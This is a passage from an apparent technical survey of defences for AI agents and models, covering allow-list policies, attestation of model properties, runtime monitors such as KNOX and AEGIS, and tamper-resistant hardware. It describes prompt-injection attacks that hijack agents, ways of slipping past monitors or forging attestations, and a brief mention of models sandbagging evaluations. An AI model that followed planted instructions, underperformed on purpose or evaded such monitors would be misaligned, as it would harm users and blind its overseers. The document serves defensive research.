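Current systems avoid the problem in similar ways. CaMeL restricts the language in which the model may write plans. In the Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues removed the tool that runs arbitrary Python code. Tether runs a program in isolation and evaluates its behavior afterward, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

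### Harmful uses of allowed actions

An allow-list is complete if it covers every route by which the agent can act and blocks everything it doesn't list. A complete list limits the agent's actions regardless of what the model has learned or read. However, it is easy to leave a route uncovered. For example, one version of Progent works as a proxy between the agent and its external tools, so it can't intercept calls to tools built into the agent.

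Even a complete list cannot restrict the purpose of an action it allows. In one of the Toolathlon attacks, the user wants interview feedback compiled into a summary file, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a "strong hire". Both goals require the agent to write to the same file with the same tool. Of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon were of this type. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent that is allowed to send email leaks sensitive data in a plausible message. Progent's scope also excludes attacks that persuade an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid choices.

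Sapien can use a second language model for a narrow check, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. An attacker may deceive this model too, but the fixed rules still determine who receives the email. The monitor cannot check answers to the user, because they involve no tool call.

### Rules written by people and rules inferred by models

People can write and test rules carefully, but they have to foresee what agents will do. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), an outside assessment of an early version of Progent, points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that writing them by hand is error-prone. Generic rules also interrupt legitimate work. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied temporal rules to recorded tool calls, and *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026)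 notes that the generic rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs.

Models can tailor rules to each task, but they also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, an older model, write AgentSpec rules. Its rules prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while the handwritten rules prevented them in all eight. For the household robot, o1's rules caught 71% of the hazards, although the paper's results table gives the share stopped as 95.56%. One rule banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

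Newer models do better but still guess wrongly about data they haven't seen. One Sapien policy required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", the name the user had written, and blocked the correct booking because the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Policies looser than necessary accounted for 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon.

*AgentGuardian* (2026) instead infers rules from records of an agent's earlier runs. This suits an agent that repeats the same job, but the records may omit rare legitimate actions, and the rules could permit any misbehaviour the records contain. The review *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that learn the user's preferences and ask the user when these don't settle a case.

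The approaches can be combined. Tether uses the same 24 general rules for every task and changes only the labels and lists of permitted sites. In Progent, an organisation can write permanent rules that take priority over any the model adds for a particular task, so a call the permanent rules forbid stays blocked.

Human review also improves inferred rules. With Progent on AgentDojo, rules inferred from the request alone cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 2.5%. The 1.0% in the table comes from a test that automatically approved every request for more permissions. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each of those requests, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed rule changes asked for more permissions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

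## Attesting tested or proved properties when the model loads

A loader, the program that reads a model's weights into memory, normally checks only that their digest matches a signed reference value. It can also require evidence about the model's behaviour, such as a proof it can check or a signed record of a test. Both ideas predate their use on neural networks.

### Code that carries a proof

Operating systems sometimes run an outside program inside their own core to save time, where an error could corrupt the whole machine. A signature shows who supplied the program. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, considers that too weak, because even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously. In the proposed scheme, the author has to supply a proof:

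1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The author writes the program and marks each loop with an invariant. A simple procedure combines program and policy into one logical formula. If the formula can be proved, the program obeys the policy. The author proves it and ships the proof with the program.
3. The recipient computes the formula again from the code that arrived and checks the proof against it. If the proof passes, the code can run without further checks.

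Altering the program in transit usually makes the proof fail. If the proof still passes, the altered program also obeys the safety policy, so the scheme needs no signature. The recipient has to trust only the checker and the safety policy. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) tested this on packet filters, small programs that select network messages. Each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and had to be checked only once. The filters then ran faster than those made safe by other methods.

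Some network verifiers can produce certificates that would do for weights what a packet filter's proof does for code. A checker that reads the actual weights rejects a certificate that doesn't fit them, whoever signed it. But a network's certificate can be far larger than a packet filter's proof. The safety policy is also harder to write, because a limit on a drug's concentration depends on the patient, while rules about memory depend only on the processor's instructions.

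### Attesting properties instead of programs

Remote attestation works from a list of approved digests. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) points out that such lists become unmanageable. For example, a program with ten optional patches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, each with its own digest. In the paper's scheme, the verifier still checks digests for the start-up software and for a virtual machine that runs portable code such as Java bytecode, but not for the applications on top. The verifier has the virtual machine check or enforce a property of whatever application it runs, such as a ban on arbitrary network connections. The verifier can also send its own analysis code, or a set of tests for the computer's floating-point arithmetic. Such tests would be useful when a proof about a neural network assumes a particular way of rounding.

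*Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (Sadeghi and Stüble, 2004) instead relies on a trusted third party to evaluate a configuration and certify that it has a given property. The verifier learns the property but not the configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble feared that companies would otherwise use digests to shut out Linux and other rival products, and that a routine patch would lock people out of data tied to the old configuration. They thought proof-carrying code might replace the third party in the long term, but in 2004 not even the companies demanding such properties could specify them formally.

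### Property cards signed by an enclave

Developers describe their models in model cards, short documents that list training data, intended uses and test scores. Readers have to take the scores on trust. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, have a trusted execution environment compute and sign each entry. Their prototype uses Intel's SGX, which protects one application at a time in an area called an enclave. A short Python script inside the enclave, the measurer, loads the model and the test data, runs the test and signs

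`"accuracy", H(model), H(test data), score`

The verifier checks the signature and looks up the enclave's own measurement in a list of the properties each measurer may attest. A script approved only for accuracy therefore cannot attest fairness. The verifier can then conclude that the approved script ran this model on this data and obtained this score. Other measurers sign records that link a model to its training data, or an output to the model and input that produced it. A verifier can use the hashes these records share to join them, for example to establish that a particular answer came from a model with a particular score.

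The signature covers the computation but not its correctness. If a training script implements a privacy method wrongly, the enclave will still sign a statement that the script used the method. The enclave also cannot check the quality of the test data, which an expert in the field has to certify.

The models had between 12,290 and 14.7 million weights. Hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the time for training or accuracy tests and about 2% to the time for computing statistics on a dataset. These figures exclude any slowdown from the enclave itself. Attesting a single answer added proportionally more time, between 40% and 3,955%, because the hardware signature takes about 30 milliseconds and the smallest model needs less than one.

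A faster method is to attest a signing key once and sign every answer with it. The paper gives the remaining overhead as 0.17 to 1.17%, and Asokan repeats these figures in the talk *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*. But the timings in the paper imply 17 to 117%. For the smallest model, signing adds 0.88 milliseconds to the original 0.75, an overhead of 117%.

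### Language models on protected GPUs

Laminator's SGX prototype does not use a GPU, so it would run large language models far too slowly. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) moved the method to Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, and an NVIDIA H100, which attests its own configuration.

Training data posed a further problem. A large dataset stays on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could change a record after the hash check. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it enters protected memory. Training reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time, so PAL\*M multiplies the hashes:

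`digest = h(record₁, 1) · h(record₂, 2) · … mod q`

Here q is a large prime. A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so every complete pass gives the same digest. Each hash includes the record's number, which exposes a host that delivers record 9 when the program requests record 2.

The table compares running times on the protected machine with and without PAL\*M. When an operation uses a dataset, the figures are for data kept on disk.

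| Operation | Model | Without | With | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Quantising | Llama-3.1-8B | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| Knowledge test (MMLU) | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Chats with 50 prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Single answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 199% |

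The paper's percentages are lower because they express the added time as a share of the new total. Most of the extra time for single answers, 27 seconds, goes to hashing, mainly of the 15-gigabyte model. A server would avoid most of it by hashing the model once at start-up and reusing the digest.

### Audits that keep the model and the questions secret

An AI company may not want to hand its weights to an auditor, and an auditor may not want to reveal the test questions, since the company could train its model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, have both sides send their material to a trusted execution environment:

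1. The environment creates a key and attests to it. After checking the attestation, the company uses the key to encrypt the model, and the auditor uses it to encrypt the audit code and questions.
2. The environment hashes everything it received, runs the audit code in a sandbox and outputs one overall result.
3. It signs a statement that ties the hashes to the result and publishes it in a public log.
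4. When the company later offers the model to users, a second environment loads it and stops if its hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed record of the model, the prompt and the audit result.

The fourth step is a load check that requires evidence about the model's behaviour. A user who verifies the record can conclude that the answer came from a model that got this result in this audit.

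The prototype ran a compressed Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It had no GPU and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same type of processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times is the ratio for the processor without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with a protected GPU to reduce the overhead to about 5 times, and PAL\*M's timings make a large reduction plausible.

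The protocol lets a company audit a compressed model and deploy the original, with an attestation that the compressed model was derived from the original. In the tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly and the original 58.9%, so an audit result for the compressed model can't be assumed to hold for the original.

Chance also affects the audit's results, because the model picks its words partly at random. On the benchmark for toxic output, the same compressed model failed in 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% of cases on three machine set-ups. The log has to record every run, because a company that could repeat the audit and publish only its best run would improve its score without changing the model's weights.

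### Tested cases and proved ranges

An attested score and a proof support different claims:

`tested: f kept the limit on each of the n inputs in file D`
`proved: f keeps the limit on every input in region R`

Suppose an enclave tests a dosing controller on 500 randomly chosen simulated patients, finds no overdose, and signs the result. The signature makes the result hard to forge, but the controller could still overdose a patient who wasn't in the test. With language models, even results on the tested cases can be misleading. Schnabl and colleagues cite evidence that some models deliberately underperform in evaluations.

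For large language models, a test score is often the best evidence available. For a small controller, the enclave could instead run a verifier such as α,β-CROWN and sign the answer "verified". The verifier covers the whole region, but a bug in it could make the enclave sign a false statement. Running a small certificate checker in the enclave is safer. A powerful machine could also do this for certificates too large for a medical device to process, so that the device would check only the signature on the result.

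### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The company publishes a commitment C, which fixes the weights much as a digest does, and proves a statement such as

`I know weights W that match C, and W scores at least 90% on test set D`

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. Researchers have built such proofs for training runs, single answers, fairness and privacy.

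The obstacle to these proofs is the computation they require. Asokan gives about 13 minutes to prove one language-model inference and about 15 minutes for one training step of the image classifier VGG11 (Laminator's version has 9.2 million weights). Duddu and colleagues cite 72 seconds for one pass over 262,144 records with logistic regression, one of the simplest models. At 13 minutes each, proofs for 500 test prompts would take four and a half days, whereas PAL\*M added one minute to a whole knowledge test. These comparisons come from researchers who favour trusted hardware, and the proof systems they cite date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may be faster.

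A zero-knowledge proof of a test score still covers only the cases tested. To establish a limit for a whole region, the company would have to prove that a certificate checker accepts its hidden weights. This is possible in principle because the checker is an ordinary program.

### Gates for model pipelines

Tan and colleagues propose a gate that uses evidence about each model to allow, quarantine or block it before training, fine-tuning or deployment. Besides the training records described earlier, the evidence includes claims about the release, such as the file format, any bundled code, malware scan results, a summary of tests and the permissions the model needs. A signature ties each claim to the digest of the exact file, so nobody can attach a good report to a different model.

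In their example, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model has no identified signer, and its format allows code to run during loading. The gate quarantines it and records what is missing. If a trial load in a sandbox then reveals unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model.

As evidence about behaviour, the proposal requires only the hashes of some basic tests, and the developer could have made up the results. A stricter gate would accept only scores signed by an enclave, or certificates that the gate can check itself.

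### A manifest for a dosing controller

A small invented controller shows how a loader could tie all the evidence together. It uses the drug equation and the limit of 40 milligrams per litre from the earlier dosing example. The software divides the present concentration c by 40 to get x, and the network then outputs a dose in milligrams:

`dose = 2,000 · relu(1 − x)`

The manifest lists six files with their digests, shortened here:

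| File | Content | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers in the network | 4be1… |
| Input scaling | Divide c by 40 | 90c7… |
| Specification | c + p · dose ≤ 40 for every c from 0 to 40 | d25a… |
| Plant parameters | kₐ = 1, kₑ = 0.1, V = 50 | 17f3… |
| Proof certificate | The calculation below | a86e… |
| Monitor | A program that stops dosing if a blood test contradicts the drug equation | 63d9… |

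From the plant parameters, each milligram of the drug adds at most p = 0.0155 milligrams per litre. For c between 0 and 40, the input to the relu is never negative, so the dose is 2,000 − 50c. The certificate then needs only one line:

`c + 0.0155 · (2,000 − 50c) = 31 + 0.225c ≤ 40`

The loader works through these steps and refuses the model if any of them fails:

1. It checks the signature on the manifest.
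2. It reads each file into protected memory and hashes that copy, so that nobody can swap the file between the check and its use. Every listed file must be present and match its digest.
3. It confirms that the certificate names the same digests for the weights, scaling, specification and plant parameters as the manifest does. Otherwise somebody could combine new weights with an old certificate.
4. It runs the certificate checker.
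5. It starts the monitor, and only then the controller.

The loader can also extend the manifest's digest into the TPM, so that a remote verifier learns which combination is running.

The hospital should supply the specification, as the recipient sets the policy in Necula's scheme. A supplier who could choose the specification might replace the limit of 40 with 400 and still attach a valid proof.

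### Changing only the scaling values

Now suppose somebody edits the scaling file so that the software divides by 80. The weights are unchanged, so a signature over them still verifies. At a concentration of 30, the network used to receive 0.75 and output a dose of 500 milligrams. It now receives 0.375 and outputs 1,250. The drug equation predicts a peak of almost 44 milligrams per litre, which is over the limit.

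The loader stops at step 2 because the scaling file no longer matches its digest. An attacker with the supplier's signing key could sign a new manifest, but the certificate would still name the old scaling file, and the loader would stop at step 3. If the attacker rewrote the certificate as well, it would have to prove that

`c + 0.0155 · (2,000 − 25c) = 31 + 0.6125c ≤ 40`

for every c up to 40. This is false, since the left side reaches 55.5, so a correct checker rejects any certificate for it. A signature alone would not have protected the patient from someone who had stolen the key.

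A patient with different constants needs a new plant file and therefore a new certificate. If V is 35 litres instead of 50, a first dose of 2,000 milligrams raises the concentration to about 44. No valid certificate exists for this patient, so the loader correctly refuses to load the policy, and the hospital needs another way to set the dose, such as a doctor. The loader can't detect that a file with V = 50 belongs to a different patient, so the monitor or the staff would have to catch that error.

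### Physical attacks on attestation hardware

A remote verifier can rely on an attestation only while the chip's signing key stays secret. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that recovers such keys by observing the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. It came only weeks after two other attacks (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker needs physical access to the machine and equipment that costs less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

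The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers, which an attacker can use to sign false reports that any verifier will accept. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and ran AI workloads with no protection. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted other signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, because its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also considers such attacks out of scope and has said that a software update cannot change how the processor encrypts memory. Servers already in use will therefore probably stay vulnerable.

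The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who rents a server and trusts the data centre's physical security. It is much less reassuring for attested properties, because a company that wants to exaggerate its model's safety score may own the server that signs the score, and can open it. Laminator and PAL\*M both use Intel technologies that the attack broke. PAL\*M explicitly excludes physical attacks, and Laminator leaves the protection of attestation keys to the manufacturers.

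A regulator could accept attestations only from processors known to be in a data centre that the company doesn't control. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects are already introducing location checks and lists of approved processors. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that a forger would have to break every platform. But each additional platform holds a copy of the secret weights and questions, so breaking any one platform would expose both.

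Zero-knowledge proofs and certificates that the recipient checks don't depend on attestation keys. If all of those keys leaked, the hospital's own loader would still reject the altered scaling file, but the hospital could no longer prove to a remote regulator that the loader had run.

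## Attesting behaviour while the system runs

Most of the evidence in the previous section is created before the policy makes its first decision in use. If an attacker takes over the dosing software an hour later, the manifest, the certificate and the values in the TPM stay the same. Researchers have therefore tried to extend attestation from what a machine has loaded to what it is doing, first for ordinary programs and recently for AI agents.

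### From program files to program runs

A running program keeps changing its memory, so a hash of that memory matches no reference value. Kil's 2008 dissertation, *Mechanisms for Protecting Software Integrity in Networked Systems*, proposed checking rules that the memory's contents must always obey. For example, when a function finishes, the program jumps back to an address stored in memory, and that address must come just after an instruction that calls the function. Attackers often overwrite this address to redirect the program.

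Kil's system, ReDAS, checks such rules from inside the operating system's kernel. It also learns rules about a program's variables from training runs, such as that a variable only ever holds 1 or 3. When it finds a violation, it seals a record in the TPM before the attack can reach the kernel, so an intruder who later controls the whole machine can't erase the evidence unnoticed. ReDAS slowed programs by 8% on average and raised no false alarms in the tests.

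Control-flow attestation records the route a program takes through its code. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, divided a program into blocks that each end in a jump. Whenever the program leaves a block, a protected component computes

`new = H(old, block number)`

Each block the program executes updates a running hash, as in the TPM's extend operation. Suppose block 1 checks whether a user has logged in, block 2 contains privileged functions and block 3 contains ordinary ones. The final value should be H(H(0, 1), 2) or H(H(0, 1), 3), both of which the verifier has computed in advance. Any other value means the program took a path its code doesn't allow. If the final value is H(H(0, 1), 2) when nobody has logged in, an attacker has probably altered the login variable.

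C-FLAT measures loops separately because each extra pass through a loop would otherwise produce a new value. The researchers tested it on a syringe pump whose program has only 13,000 instructions. They exclude attacks that change data without changing the program's route through its code. For example, if a program sends part of its memory over the network, an attacker can make it send a secret key instead without changing the recorded route.

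### A flight recorder for drones

Larger control programs produce too many events to record in full. The flight software of a common type of drone generates over 3.1 million a second, and recording them all with existing methods added 522% to its running time, enough to stop the drone from flying. *ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides such software into isolated compartments. It records detailed routes only inside critical compartments, such as the one that keeps the drone level, and elsewhere records only jumps between compartments. With the levelling controller marked as critical, the slowdown was 10.7% and no task missed its deadline.

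ARI also records start and end times. In one test, the researchers simulated jamming of most GPS messages, which made an unimportant task finish early. The flight controller then ran at irregular intervals, which can make a drone unstable. The recorded times revealed the irregularity.

When a drone has a poor network connection, the verifier often receives the log only after the flight. The log can then help an investigator, but it arrives too late to prevent a crash. In *ARTO*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider such delays incompatible with real-time control. Their system checks segments of the route on the vehicle and leaves the complete check to the remote verifier.

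### Why the route reveals little about a neural network

The cruise controller evaluates the same formula in the same order whether the car brakes or speeds up, so if the processor computes relu with a single "maximum" instruction, as is common, C-FLAT produces the same value for every decision.

A programmer could write relu as a branch instead. The route would then show which of the 50 units were on, but the acceleration would still vary between inputs that turn on the same units. An attacker could also turn braking into accelerating by changing the output weights w₂ or b₂, which affect the acceleration but not the route.

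Some developers deliberately remove what variation there is in the path a program takes through its code. *Privado* (2018) describes a tool that finds branches in neural-network code that depend on private inputs and rewrites them so that the path no longer reveals those inputs. This protects users' privacy but also removes information that a verifier could have used.

Recording the route a program takes through its code can still reveal that the wrong network ran. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extends this method, called control-flow attestation, to graphics processors, where threads run in groups of 32 and one record can often serve a whole group. The paper describes a robot whose software chooses among several approved models. An attacker could replace the obstacle detector with another approved model that outputs "no obstacle" for most images. The main processor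 and the graphics processor would each record a normal route. WarpGuard detects the swap by checking each launch of a graphics program against a list of those allowed at that point in the main program.

A verifier can also recheck the weights during use. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a system that pauses at regular intervals while a language model generates text, copies a few randomly chosen layers into protected memory and checks a watermark in their weights. If an attacker has altered one layer out of 32 and each check covers two, the chance of missing the change after t checks is (30/32)ᵗ. This is still 4% after 50 checks, by which point the model could have produced 500 tokens if the system checks every ten tokens.

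### Tying an output to a sensor reading

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) attests single decisions on small devices. The verifier sends a fresh challenge. The device then reads its camera and runs the network, while a protected component prevents other software from interfering. That component signs a record that ties the challenge to the code, the model and the result. In the prototype, this added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time. The verifier doesn't need to see the picture, which protects the privacy of people in it.

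The record can show that the approved network returned "no pedestrian" for what this camera captured after the challenge, but not that the road was clear. To judge whether it was clear, the verifier needs separate evidence about how often the network misses pedestrians.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

People who use an agent over the internet can't see whether its developer runs the safety checks that the developer advertises. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, let the developer prove this without revealing the agent:

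1. The developer puts a public guardrail and a public wrapper program into a trusted execution environment, which measures both.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent, which the hardware doesn't measure.
3. A user sends a request x. The wrapper passes it to the agent and applies the guardrail before releasing the response r.
4. The hardware signs the measurement together with H(x, r).
5. The user computes the expected measurement from the public code, recomputes H(x, r) and checks the signature.

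The researchers altered the guardrail's code ten times, and the signed record and the response 100 times each. Verification detected every change. The protected environment slowed the agent and guardrails by 25 to 38%, and each signature added a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one, mainly because the whole guardrail system has to fit in protected memory.

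The signature supports only the first of these statements:

`ran: guardrail g processed response r`
`adequate: g stops every response that breaks rule P`

One of the guardrails was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. It recognised 54% of the unsafe examples in the test data, and unsafe responses that it misses could still carry valid proofs. A dishonest developer can also deliberately search for harmful answers that pass the public guardrail. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that shows a valid proof while misleading its users.

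Even the claim that the guardrail ran needs qualification. Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the attested wrapper could show which service it called but not which weights that service used. The private agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to prompts, with no executable code of its own.

### A signed plan and a signed record

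The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, controlled environments where companies test AI systems before release. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built one for agents. It uses an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor with protected memory, so regulators can check what an agent did without receiving its weights.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise `report.csv` and email the summary to an auditor:

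1. A planning model that sees only the request writes an ordered list of expected tool calls. It also lists the applicable privacy laws, the permitted system calls (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file) and conditions for stopping. The protected environment signs this manifest together with a hash of the request.
2. A second model carries out the task and proposes one tool call at a time. A monitor accepts a call only if H(proposed call) = H(expected call) at that point in the list.
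3. If a call would disclose personal data, a third model judges whether the applicable law allows it.
4. The monitor records every call and verdict. The record also ties each model's output to its input and a digest of its weights.

If a planted instruction in the report makes the agent try to email somebody else, the changed address gives a different hash and the monitor blocks the call. This exact matching suits tasks whose details the planner knows in advance, but it can't handle a refund whose recipient the agent first has to look up, as Sapien's policies can.

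The entries form a hash chain, like the measurements in a TPM. The processor signs the chain's final value and a digest of the record's structure, which shows how the work branched among several agents. One hardware signature takes about 4 milliseconds, and recording and signing together added less than 1% to the running time.

The tests used 400 short scenarios with 40 simulated applications, including Gmail and Slack. As expected, the monitor made no mistakes about tool calls or stopping conditions, because it checks both by exact comparison. System calls made inside a tool are harder to control because the monitor can't detect them. Across 100 cases of unauthorised actions, the monitor alone prevented 74%, and adding filters in the operating system's kernel raised this to 100%.

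The judge of privacy law made mistakes, and its results varied with the model that carried out the tasks:

| Model carrying out the task | Forbidden disclosures blocked | Permitted disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

With Gemma, about 18% of the forbidden disclosures went through, which contradicts the paper's summary that the monitor prevents any deviation. For each of them, the signed record would show that the approved judge examined the disclosure and did not find it unlawful. A regulator can verify that the judge reached this verdict, but has to test the judge separately to learn how often it is wrong. The planner needs similar scrutiny, because the monitor also enforces bad plans.

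Duddu and colleagues write that a verifier can confirm afterwards that the kernel enforced the limits on network access. But they concede that the hardware signature covers the machine's state at launch and cannot show that the software installed the kernel filters for a particular request. They propose adding the filters to a measurement register, which would close this gap.

### Comparing an agent's actions with its job

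Research computing clusters present a different problem. An agent there runs with its user's permissions, which may cover several projects, and reads files that many other people can edit. If a planted instruction takes it over, every login and permission check still succeeds. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call this a hijacked authorised agent. Their system, AEGIS, compares the agent's actions with the job it was given:

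1. A profile lists what the job may do, including which files it may open, which network addresses it may contact, which programs it may start and how much data it may send. A user can write the profile, adapt a template or have a language model derive it from the task. AEGIS signs it and binds it to the job's number in the cluster's scheduler, so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive profile.
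2. A small program in the kernel of each computer records the agent's system calls for opening, reading and writing files, connecting to other machines, sending data and starting programs.
3. Once a second, a collector signs the record and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the record with the profile. It also looks for links between agents, for example when one writes a file that another reads soon afterwards.
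5. Depending on the severity of a violation, AEGIS slows the job, removes its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

The researchers staged four types of attack on one large server, three times each. AEGIS detected all twelve:

| Attack | Median time to detection | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a shared project file | 500.27 ms | 68 bytes |
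| Instruction left in a temporary folder by another user's job | 500.13 ms | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool that returns hidden instructions | 500.19 ms | 519 bytes |
| Several agents working together to smuggle data out | 500.19 ms | 503 bytes |

The times are nearly identical because the researchers started each attack halfway through the one-second interval. An attack that starts just after a report could run for almost a full second, plus the time AEGIS needs to stop the job. The amounts of data are small because the test attacks tried to send very little. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, an agent could send about 60 megabytes in half a second, enough for many confidential documents.

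A shorter interval reduces the possible damage. With an interval of a tenth of a second, detection took 50 milliseconds and the verifier used 0.44% of processor time, compared with 0.04% at one second. The recording program adds more overhead. It made reading files take 28% longer in tests that did nothing else, although ordinary jobs read files less intensively.

#### What the small test can support

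The researchers replayed the four attacks in a simulation, switching off one check at a time to see which mattered. The system caught three of the four attacks when any one of these checks was off: limits on data volume, detection of sensitive files, links between agents, or signatures of known injections. It caught none when it used only rules about file paths.

Signatures here are text patterns that resemble known attacks, such as hidden instructions or encoded commands. In the simulation, AEGIS needed these patterns to catch the compromised tool, although Li and colleagues present it as a system that defines permitted behaviour instead of recognising malicious text. The signature layer is off by default, and an attacker could reword the instruction to avoid a known pattern.

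Each of the four checks was needed to catch exactly one of the four attacks, so the checks complement each other on these examples. But with only four attacks, all designed by AEGIS's developers, the test gives little evidence of how often the system would catch a new one.

The evidence on false alarms is also thin. AEGIS raised no alert during six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total, some of them close to the permitted limits. Even if those actions were a random sample of real work, this result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7% per action. On a cluster where agents perform thousands of actions an hour, even a far lower rate would stop many legitimate jobs.

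If the profile leaves out a type of action, AEGIS cannot flag its misuse, and Li and colleagues recommend human review of any profile that a template or model supplies. AEGIS can also miss some leaks when the profile is correct. An agent has to send text to the company that runs its language model, and AEGIS can't read this encrypted traffic. A hijacked agent could hide its own project's data in those messages and stay below the volume limit. The evidence is also reliable only if the kernel and the collector are, and an intruder with full control of the computer could falsify it.

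### Verdicts that arrive too late

A half-second delay may be acceptable for a data-analysis job, but a vehicle keeps moving while the verifier works. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) treats an attestation as useful only if the evidence is valid, the evidence is recent, and the verdict arrives before a physical deadline that depends on the vehicle's speed and distance. The study combined simulated driving with measurements from a real TPM and verifier, and found that the interval between attestations matters about as much as the time taken to reach a verdict.

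Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second attests once a second, and the verifier needs 0.2 seconds to reach a verdict. In the worst case, the verdict arrives 1.2 seconds after the state it describes, and the car has moved 24 metres in that time. Halving the verifier's time reduces this distance to 22 metres, while halving the interval between attestations reduces it to 14 metres, which the operator can do without buying new hardware.

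A monitor on the vehicle still has to stop dangerous actions. KNOX works this way for agents: its monitor decides before each tool call whether to allow it, and the remote verifier reads the record later. AEGIS detects violations only after they happen, so a cluster that holds very sensitive files would also need to block attempts to open them.

### Attesting a monitor whose rule has a proof

Proofs about monitors can supply some of the missing evidence that a rule is adequate. For example, Tether's theorem states that secret data never reaches the agent. If protected hardware attested that the exact version of Tether covered by the theorem was running and that the agent had no other way to act, a remote party could rely on the theorem as well as the signature, provided the theorem's assumptions held.

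No comparable theorem exists for a rule such as "give no misleading financial advice". An enclave could instead sign the guardrail's test score, which users could demand along with proof that the guardrail ran. Many users would probably want a better guardrail than one that scores 54%. Jin and colleagues expect most users to rely on experts to decide which guardrails are good enough.

### Enforcement in tamper-resistant hardware

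KNOX, like PAL\*M, does not cover physical attacks, which an AI company could carry out on its own servers. In 2025, Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees to address this. Their design places a second processor next to each AI chip and encloses both in a tamper-resistant case. The second processor monitors how the AI chip is used and can block work that breaks agreed rules. The guarantees are called flexible because these rules can be updated. The rules could, for example, limit the computation used to train a model or require a model to pass certain tests before deployment.

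This was only a proposal for a device. Its case would have to resist tampering by a company or government with a laboratory and plenty of time. Shielding the connection between processor and memory would make attacks like TEE.fail harder, but nobody can test in advance against every method an attacker might develop.

Updatable rules also give power to whoever can change them. A government that controlled the updates might disable a rival country's computers, and anyone who stole the signing key could do the same. Requiring several parties to approve each update reduces this danger but lets any of them delay an urgent fix.

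A chip can count operations, compare digests and check signed test results, but it can't easily determine what a computation is for, because a model uses the same kinds of arithmetic to write an honest email and a fraudulent one. Guardrails or monitors would still have to evaluate an agent's actions, although the hardware could block the agent from running without them. Chips sold without the extra processor wouldn't be covered by the scheme until their owners replaced them.
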